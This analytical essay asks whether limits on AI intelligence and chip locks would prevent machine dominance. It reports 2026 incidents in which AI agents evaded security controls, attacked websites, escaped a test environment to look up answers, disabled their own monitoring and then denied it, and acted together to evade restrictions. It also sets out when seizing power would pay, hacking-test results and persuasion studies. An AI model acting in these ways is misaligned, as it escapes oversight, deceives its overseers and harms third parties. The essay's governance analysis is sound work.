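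In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute at AI companies. In their estimates, labour replaced compute easily if all experiments counted alike, but hardly at all if only experiments near the size of the best models mattered. They could not tell from the available data which assumption was right.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The smaller share for compute is weak evidence that compute is scarcer than staff. Both trades were hypothetical, so the answers are guesses.

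### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the assessment with two others, had worked on the economic model, as the references in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* show.

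METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress had depended on growing compute.

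METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the extra speed is simply split in that proportion, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster engineer does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but it similarly cautioned that this almost certainly overstated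 the gain in productivity.

METR looked for shortages of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress within 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding changed several times as new details came in, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little of the work entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

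Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which a reader would most need to judge whether natural limits are close. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

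METR also lists reasons why its estimate may be wrong. The index measures tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and index scores have sometimes understated the effect of new models on real work.

The acceleration is still good evidence that software can speed up without a matching change in compute. It does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding chips during the year, and a test of self-sustaining growth would have to hold the number of chips constant. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they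 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Slower progress on real research

Results from inside OpenAI point to a slower pace. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasters rely too heavily on tidy tests, and that the gap between their forecasts and real work is widening.

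Naam is right that test results do not carry over directly to a company's daily work. That is a reason to forecast progress some years later, but it is hardly a sign that a natural limit is near. The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, and on tasks of four to eight hours it nearly tripled, from 13% to 35%.

The second concerns gains that developers can make only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, calculated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, which at first used so little compute that companies could multiply the amount cheaply. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of their budgets, probably in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI found a single jump when reasoning models arrived,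 which partly fits this explanation. But those models also improved two to three times as fast afterwards, and METR's results from Anthropic show no slowdown up to October 2026, though one could still come in 2027.

### Above or below human level

On 13 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

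Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two differ by about ten years on roughly the same event, and neither expects a natural limit to keep machines below human level permanently. Erdil's date would give governments much more time to act, but anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous would still see a need for a law.

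A rough calculation supports the view that the limits lie above human level, though by an uncertain margin. Suppose training runs grow a hundredfold by around 2030, when the shortages stop them growing further. If algorithms improve threefold a year until then, effective compute will have grown about 3,600-fold, and at sixfold a year it will have grown about 34,000-fold. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that is 1.3 to 1.7 times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Today's models already surpass most experts in parts of mathematics and hacking, so a further gain of this size would probably take them past people in many more fields. They might still fall short of people in judgement and in projects that last for years, where developers lack good feedback. If money runs out in 2027, most of the gain will take longer.

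Companies could learn much more about whether a chip shortage would stop progress by holding a research group's chips and human staff constant for six months, letting it use each new model as it arrives, and measuring how fast its algorithms improve. If improvement kept speeding up, a shortage of chips would not stop it for long. If improvement slowed down even though the models were getting better at research, the bottleneck would be computing power for experiments, and a cap on compute for research would be more effective than critics expect.

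Even without an experiment, companies could publish the figures that Cunningham and colleagues most want to see: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also suggest tracking the number of researchers and how they spend their time, and reporting sensitive data to governments confidentially. If there is a natural limit below human level, these figures would show progress slowing while companies keep adding chips and AI researchers. METR could also look for such a limit by repeating its test of whether models can design useful evaluations. If the models still produce none by the end of 2028, after two more years of growth in compute, Patel's forecast for 2030 will look much too early.

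## Restrictions built into AI systems and chips

Engineers could choose where a built-in restriction takes effect, whereas a shortage takes effect wherever supplies run out. Although Louis Del Monte had warned that no law restricts machine intelligence, he said in an interview for *Hard-Wired AI* (Faggella, 2015) that he did not want to "halt AI or limit intelligence". He wanted hardware in the machine that would limit its ability to harm people.

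Del Monte proposed circuits, which he called "Asimov chips", with built-in rules modeled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Under that law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Before the machine acted, the circuit would work through a decision tree, checking, for example, whether the action would hurt someone. According to Emerj's *Why We Must Hardwire AI*, he did not want to rely on software because people break laws and treaties all the time, and a machine might also break rules in its software.

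### The robots in Lausanne

The 2009 experiment in Lausanne prompted Del Monte to write his book. According to Emerj's account, researchers programmed robots to cooperate in finding food and to switch on a light when they found it. After about 50 generations, some robots stopped cooperating, and by the 200th, none of them switched on their lights. Del Monte told Business Insider that the robots were "also learning self-preservation".

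The original paper, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), describes a different experiment, in which the robots were not programmed to cooperate. The researchers simulated 100 groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source, which looked alike from a distance. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also flash a blue light that the others could see. After each round, the researchers kept the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores and mixed and mutated their "genes" to produce the next generation. They did this for 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

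At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so blue light became a clue to where the food was. But only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that flashed less near the food attracted fewer competitors and scored higher, so flashing there became rarer but never stopped. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, the other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost little by flashing.

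This result does not support Del Monte's inference about self-preservation. Each robot's controller consisted of 33 fixed numbers that linked its sensors to its wheels and light, so no robot learned anything during its life. The scores rewarded time near food, not survival. One can still call the result deception in a loose sense. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal and robot behaviour, concludes from related experiments at the same laboratory that behaviour that works as deception can arise in very simple systems. It suggests comparing how complex and flexible the deception is, and these robots would rank very low on both.

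The researchers' scoring rule explains the result better than the idea that the robots wanted it. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes another experiment, in which robots pushed tokens to a wall. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned a point for everyone in the group, while a small one earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in all 20 runs. When it held both sizes, unrelated robots always specialised in the small ones. So the experiments do support a more modest worry, which MIRI shares, that selecting for a score can produce behaviour nobody asked for.

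Mitri and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that resembles Del Monte's remedy. They stopped the robots from controlling their lights and made the lights flash half the time, regardless of location. Those robots could not conceal the food. The restriction worked because it applied to one light with two states, but a rule like "do no harm" is much harder to build into a circuit.

### What an Asimov chip would have to know

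Del Monte's example is a machine that shakes your hand without crushing it. A circuit could ensure that by limiting the force of the grip. But if the machine sends an email, buys shares or writes a program, the circuit has to predict the effects. To judge the plans of a system cleverer than people, the circuit would need to understand them, which would make it a capable AI system with its own alignment problem.

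The circuit would also have to be extremely accurate. For example, if a machine took a million actions a day, one of them harmful, and the circuit classified 99% of actions correctly, it would have a 1% chance of missing the harmful one. It would also block about 10,000 harmless actions a day, so few owners would leave it switched on.

Hardware has an advantage because a system that can rewrite its own software can't rewire its circuits. But Del Monte also expected each generation of machines to design the next without human help. Those machines would then have to put the Asimov chip into their successors, and they might have no reason to.

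### Removing dangerous abilities

Developers can instead try to keep a model from ever acquiring a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026. According to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It did not want a freely available model to advance the hacking abilities of such models.

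Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

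The removal clearly had an effect, since the model failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise. But it took away only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points), so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

The rest of the gain probably came from general skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after pretraining, across hundreds of fields. A model that gets better at reading programs and finding their errors also gets better at exploiting them. Similarly, the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. Removing material should work best for knowledge that appears in few texts and is hard to work out from the rest.

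CTC Sentinel distinguishes the knowledge in a model from the answers it gives users. Developers usually restrict the answers by training the model to refuse, but this offers little protection once people can download the model. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguard they can. Hackers have already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Leaving a skill out of a model is safer than training the model to refuse, because users can't unlock a skill the model lacks. Somebody with enough chips and the right training material could still add the skills that Moonshot left out of its model.

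The cuts also make models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find faults in their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting faults is probably somewhat worse at finding them too. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can avoid this tradeoff by choosing who uses it. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for security work.

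### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Aguirre would restrict a system's design rather than its individual skills. He advises developers to leave out at least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A highly intelligent system without autonomy can't carry out a plan by itself. A system that knows only protein chemistry can't look for another way to carry out its plan when people block the first, and a system with low intelligence won't accomplish much even if it tries.

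Autonomy is easy to restore, because a short program can turn a passive model into an agent by feeding its answers back to it as instructions and letting it use a computer. Developers could also combine separate parts into a system that has all three properties. Even the arrangement Aguirre prefers, in which general models direct specialised ones, might be autonomous, general and highly capable as a whole. A rule based on his advice would therefore have to cover what people connect to a model as well as the model itself.

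His advice also goes against what companies want to sell. Customers save less labour if they have to approve every step than if they can hand over a whole project, so the leading developers have built agents that work alone for long periods on many kinds of task.

### Locks in the chip

Restrictions in the chip are closer to Del Monte's idea, but the chip would only have to count operations, check a signature or block a connection, not judge harm. Aguirre lists several such functions and says a "governor" could control them. By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but it could also be a public body or several parties who all have to sign.

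Each chip would exchange data only with chips on a permitted list. Large training runs need very fast links between chips, so a short list would limit their size.

*Metered use.* A chip would do a licensed amount of computing and then stop until it received a new licence. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, has a licence for 10²³ FLOP. The licence would run out after

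10²³ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

If the governor refused to renew it, the cluster would stop that day, whatever the software on it was trying to do.

*Speed limits.* The hardware would restrict how fast a finished model runs. Aguirre suggests an initial legal maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is very generous. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the limit would let it produce up to 50 million tokens a second, roughly as much as 15 million people talking at once. The limit would have to be far lower to address Aguirre's own worry that people can't supervise a system that works 100 times as fast as they do.

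Only the components of these locks are in wide use:

| Function | What already exists | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections | Phones that install only approved system software | Chips that refuse to join an unapproved cluster |
| Metered use | IBM and Intel products whose extra capacity the maker unlocks | Licences for a set number of AI operations |
| Speed limits | Makers' remote control over some processor features | A maximum speed for running a model |
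| Switching off from a distance | Apple devices that lock after a theft | Data centres that stop without a fresh licence |
| Proof of what a chip has done | Secret keys inside chips, which can sign messages | Proof of the code, data and compute behind a whole model |

Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the relevant AI chips already had the hardware for a first version of these restrictions. Baker and colleagues were more cautious that year about whether such hardware would stop determined cheats. Both can be right, since a first version need not withstand a government. Phone locks have held up well, but mostly against thieves who have one phone and little money, whereas a state could take apart thousands of identical chips in a laboratory.

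A chip lock also makes safety depend on whoever holds the keys. A superintelligence might find it easier to deceive the officials who issue licences, or to break into their computers, than to defeat the chip. People could also misuse the keys. Aguirre concedes that within a country his scheme looks much like nationalising computing power, though he thinks that is safer than nationalising the most powerful AI itself. Requiring signatures from several governors would reduce both dangers, but any one of them might then be able to shut down everyone's data centres.

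### Agents that crossed their boundaries in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, as Ding and Anderson report. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of many incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute and looked up the test answers online, but it did not try to break into other companies' sites.

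These incidents show that a capable agent may treat a boundary as just another obstacle to its task, even when nobody has told it to break out. The boundaries were instructions, software and network settings, not locked chips, so the incidents are not evidence that chip locks fail.

Two later cases at OpenAI are more worrying because they concerned the safety systems themselves. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Del Monte's preference for hardware looks sensible here, since a system can't switch off a restriction it can't reach.

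The number of incidents does not show how often restrictions fail, because the companies have not said how many times they held. Even a boundary that holds in 99.99% of tasks would fail 100 times in a million. That is tolerable if each failure does little damage, as Anthropic said of its own cases, but not if a single failure could be irreversible. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites better than telling an agent to leave them alone, but it also makes the evaluations less like real use.

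### Who would pay for a restriction

A developer that restricts its AI system bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose making a system less autonomous would lose a company $500 million in sales but spare the public $5 billion in expected damage. If courts would make the company pay for only 2% of that damage, the restriction would save it $100 million, which is less than it would lose in sales. If a stricter law raised the share to 20%, the restriction would save the company $1 billion, which is more than it would lose.

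Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change the calculation in this way. He would make developers strictly liable, hold every company involved responsible, make executives personally liable under criminal law in some cases, and let judges halt dangerous work. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. He thinks governments could introduce liability rules quickly, but that preventing large-scale disasters will take regulation.

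Moonshot's cuts are weak evidence that companies will restrict themselves without a rule. Moonshot gave up little performance by making them, since the model still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test. The company also had reason to expect a rule. Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with weaker hacking skills, and Ding and Anderson connect the change with the Chinese government's plan to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The government published its draft of the ban only about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, too late to affect the model's training, so if regulation influenced Moonshot, it was because the company anticipated it. Anyone who wants an open model with better hacking skills can still download DeepSeek's.

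Chip makers face the same problem, because buyers will normally prefer a chip that nobody else can switch off. Del Monte saw that some countries would not adopt his hardware rules voluntarily, and he wanted international treaties in place before anyone used autonomous weapons.

A legal limit needs technical enforcement, because nobody can see from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors can examine records, but the company keeps those records and could falsify them. If the chips stop at the limit, a company has to tamper with the hardware to exceed it, and inspectors can look for signs of tampering. Aguirre also expects built-in limits to be less intrusive, since the chips could report how much they compute without revealing the model or its data.

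Chip makers would have to start adding locks well before the locks are needed to enforce a limit. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, half of all chips will have one after a year and seven eighths after three years. But unless makers can add locks to chips they have already sold, about 20 million unlocked chips will remain, and inspectors will have to track those by ordinary means until they wear out.

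## Whether limiting intelligence would prevent machine dominance

Even if the locks in the chips work and every AI system in the world stays below a legal limit on intelligence, people may not remain in charge. That depends on the last step of Del Monte's claim, from machines that surpass people to machines that dominate them. The limit protects people if power comes mainly from superior intelligence, but machines could gain power while staying within it if power comes largely from other things.

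### What humans have over other animals

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, points out in *The Silent Consensus* that no other species seriously competes with us for control over resources. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018) that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of all mammals by weight. If our intelligence gave us this dominance, machines far more intelligent than us might come to dominate us in the same way.

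Human brains have been about their present size for at least 100,000 years, and for most of that time there were at most a few million people, who lived by hunting and gathering. Human dominance has grown enormously since then, though individual intelligence probably changed little. The number of people, their ability to cooperate, and the knowledge each generation inherited all grew too. Intelligence was still necessary, since gorillas had just as long and built nothing comparable. The comparison with gorillas is therefore a reason to worry about large numbers of connected machines at human level, as well as about a single machine far above it.

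The comparison also leaves out that people design AI systems and have a chance to test them or switch them off, whereas gorillas could do none of these things with humans.

### Why a capable system might seek power

A machine that could take power might not try to. MIRI responds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and much of the case for prohibition rests on this claim. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom added that high intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind.

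This argument works best for open-ended goals. A system that only wants to translate a document by noon gains nothing from owning a power station. Seeking power is also risky, because people may catch the system and shut it down. Let *q* be the chance that a system reaches its goal if it obeys people, *w* the chance if it has seized power, and *p* the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds. If failure means it never reaches the goal, trying pays when

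*p* × *w* > *q*

Suppose *w* is 0.9. If people mostly share a system's goal and *q* is 0.6, the system should try only if its chance of success, *p*, is at least 67%. If people would almost never let it have what it wants and *q* is 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. Better alignment raises *q*, and a limit on intelligence lowers *p*. But *p* also depends on how many copies of the system there are, what they can reach and who is watching them.

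Most systems may never seek power, but a few ambitious ones could matter more than the rest. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the podcaster Liron Shapira and the AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan argue over whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI whose goal is to conquer the universe. If one system in a thousand doubled its resources every year and the others stayed as they were, it would have more than all the others combined after ten years. The other systems could prevent this by acting together early, as people do against criminals, but only if they noticed the threat and cared enough to act.

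### Why the cleverest people do not rule

Among people, intelligence is only loosely connected with power. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer reported in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), a study of Swedish men, that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Many men who scored higher never ran one. A president has power because soldiers obey orders, banks honour the government's payments and most citizens accept the election result. A newly built AI system has no money, legal standing or reputation of its own.

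This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence automatically turns into power, but it is less reassuring about machines than about clever people. Each person has one body and limited working hours, while a capable AI system can run as thousands of copies. If it is good at something people will pay for, it can also earn the resources it lacks.

Law and trust also restrain people partly because rulers need other people's help. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* that a democratic leader who wants to be a tyrant still needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and they can refuse. Once AI does both jobs, whoever commands the AI no longer needs their consent. Alexander is worried about human tyrants, but a machine in power wouldn't need their consent either. So the objection is strong today but will get weaker as machines take over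 more of the work.

### Breaking into networks

Hacking could give a machine money, information and computers. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hardest hacking test so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with separate zones for office work, administration and research. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic and had automated protection on its machines. The AI models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the research zone's administrator password. AISI had not planted a way in.

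Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, since a model with a lower rate would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time.

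Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them without their usual safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result therefore shows that these models, once they have a foothold, can take over a well-protected network that nobody is watching, but not that they can evade a good security team. Irregular's *Assessing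 GPT-6 Astra*, which covers an outside test on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones.

Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. An attacker would not need to succeed often. At $168 an attempt, $1 million buys about 6,000 attempts, and if 1% worked, the attacker would get into about 60 networks.

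Breaking into networks falls far short of ruling people. Criminals have done it for decades without governing a country, because owners can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups. A hacking system would come closer to dominance if it obtained something people couldn't take back, such as copies of itself running on computers nobody could find, or if it controlled services people couldn't do without. AISI did not test for either. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations, without permission, more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so the kind of unauthorized behavior seen in the 2026 incidents does not seem to be becoming less common as models get better at hacking.

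### Persuading people

A machine that could talk people into helping it would need less force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The figures below are changes in rating relative to a non-political chat.

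| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. No human persuader beat the AI average by a statistically significant margin. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

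The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

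Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. So AI can persuade people in a conversation devoted to an issue, but it has trouble drawing them into such a conversation during everyday use.

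Campaigns face the same difficulty. One Democratic firm sent more than 3 million AI-written texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each text went to a different voter and each conversation was as persuasive as those in the experiments, the average voter on the list would have moved by 0.15 points. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterms* describes a similar result for AI-generated ads, on which sponsors spent more than $187 million. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that the superhuman persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world.

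Distrust also makes AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short warning telling some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated.

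All this evidence concerns ordinary people and modest requests. A machine seeking power might need only a few helpers, such as an engineer with the right password or an official who renews chip licences, and none of these studies tested whether AI could persuade such people to break the rules. But looking for helpers could expose the machine. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would help it and one in ten would report the approach. If it asked them one after another, it would have about a 1% chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. Its chances would be much better if it could tell beforehand whom to ask.

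### Many systems, none above the limit

Del Monte's warning was also about how interconnected machines may become, which a limit on each system's intelligence does not address.

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by number. If it runs a model with a trillion parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, so the centre can produce

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) / (2 × 10¹²) = 20 million tokens a second

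That is enough for 200,000 copies of the model, each writing about 30 times as fast as a person talks. Chips often run finished models less efficiently than this, so the real number may be several times lower. But even 50,000 human-level copies, running without rest and with instant access to each other's notes, could do things that no person can, though none of them would exceed a limit set at human level.

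On a single project, how fast workers are may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 weeks, and 50 of those weeks consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Extra workers can share the other 950 weeks of work, but the project will still take at least 50 weeks unless the workers are faster.

| Copies at work | Time at human speed | Time at 30 times human speed |
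|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| 100 | 60 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| 1,000 | 51 weeks | 1.7 weeks |

In this example, a law that cut the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 would hardly slow the project, while a law that limited the copies to human speed would make it take 30 times as long. The calculation covers only thinking, since laboratory experiments do not speed up with the model. For work that divides easily, such as attacking thousands of separate networks or filling thousands of jobs, the number of copies matters as much as their speed.

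Legislators could try to treat a network of copies as one system. The Sanders-Casar bill might then cover it, because the network could exceed people in most domains even if no single copy did. But the same reasoning would apply to a large company that uses AI throughout, and an inspector would have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

Craig Kaplan thinks a network of many AIs would be safer than one powerful system, because they could check each other's work faster than people can think. He puts the chance of doom at 10% and believes such networks could reduce it to below 0.01%. That reduction depends on the checkers making different mistakes. If each of five checkers independently misses 10% of dangerous plans, only one plan in 100,000 gets past all five. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, one in ten gets through. Connected agents may also help each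 other instead of reporting each other, as when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents together evaded the company's restrictions in July.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes a different assumption, that one AI with a single set of goals would take over the world and keep control of it. The essay argues that no agent could stay coherent enough to do this. That may be right, but dominance doesn't require a single ruler. Humans dominate other animals despite disagreeing with each other, and our disagreements do little to help gorillas.

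### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. These changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that make money from AI can lobby for laws that let AI do more, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have good reason to agree.

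Workers could lose most of their bargaining power if AI takes over their work. If workers produce 60% of a country's output, a general strike costs it most of its income. If AI takes over 95% of their work, the same strike costs 3%, and a government could wait for it to end. States that rely on oil revenue have been in a somewhat similar position, and many give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That suggests countries should put protections in place before they need them.

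People would still have votes and property even without jobs, and they could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these rights might erode slowly, because they depend on institutions that would no longer need people. Nobody has seen this happen in a whole society, and it is hard to say how fast it would happen. Stock, who does not share the usual fears of doom, expects something milder but related. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he thinks a superintelligence would have no need to enslave people, because they already serve AI so willingly.

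Gradual disempowerment reduces what a limit on intelligence can achieve. In the earlier invented example, a limit cut the overall risk from 24% to 10%, assuming ordinary AI had only a 2% chance of displacing people by itself. If that chance is 20%, the same limit cuts the risk only from 28% to 23%.

### Whether people would hand over control anyway

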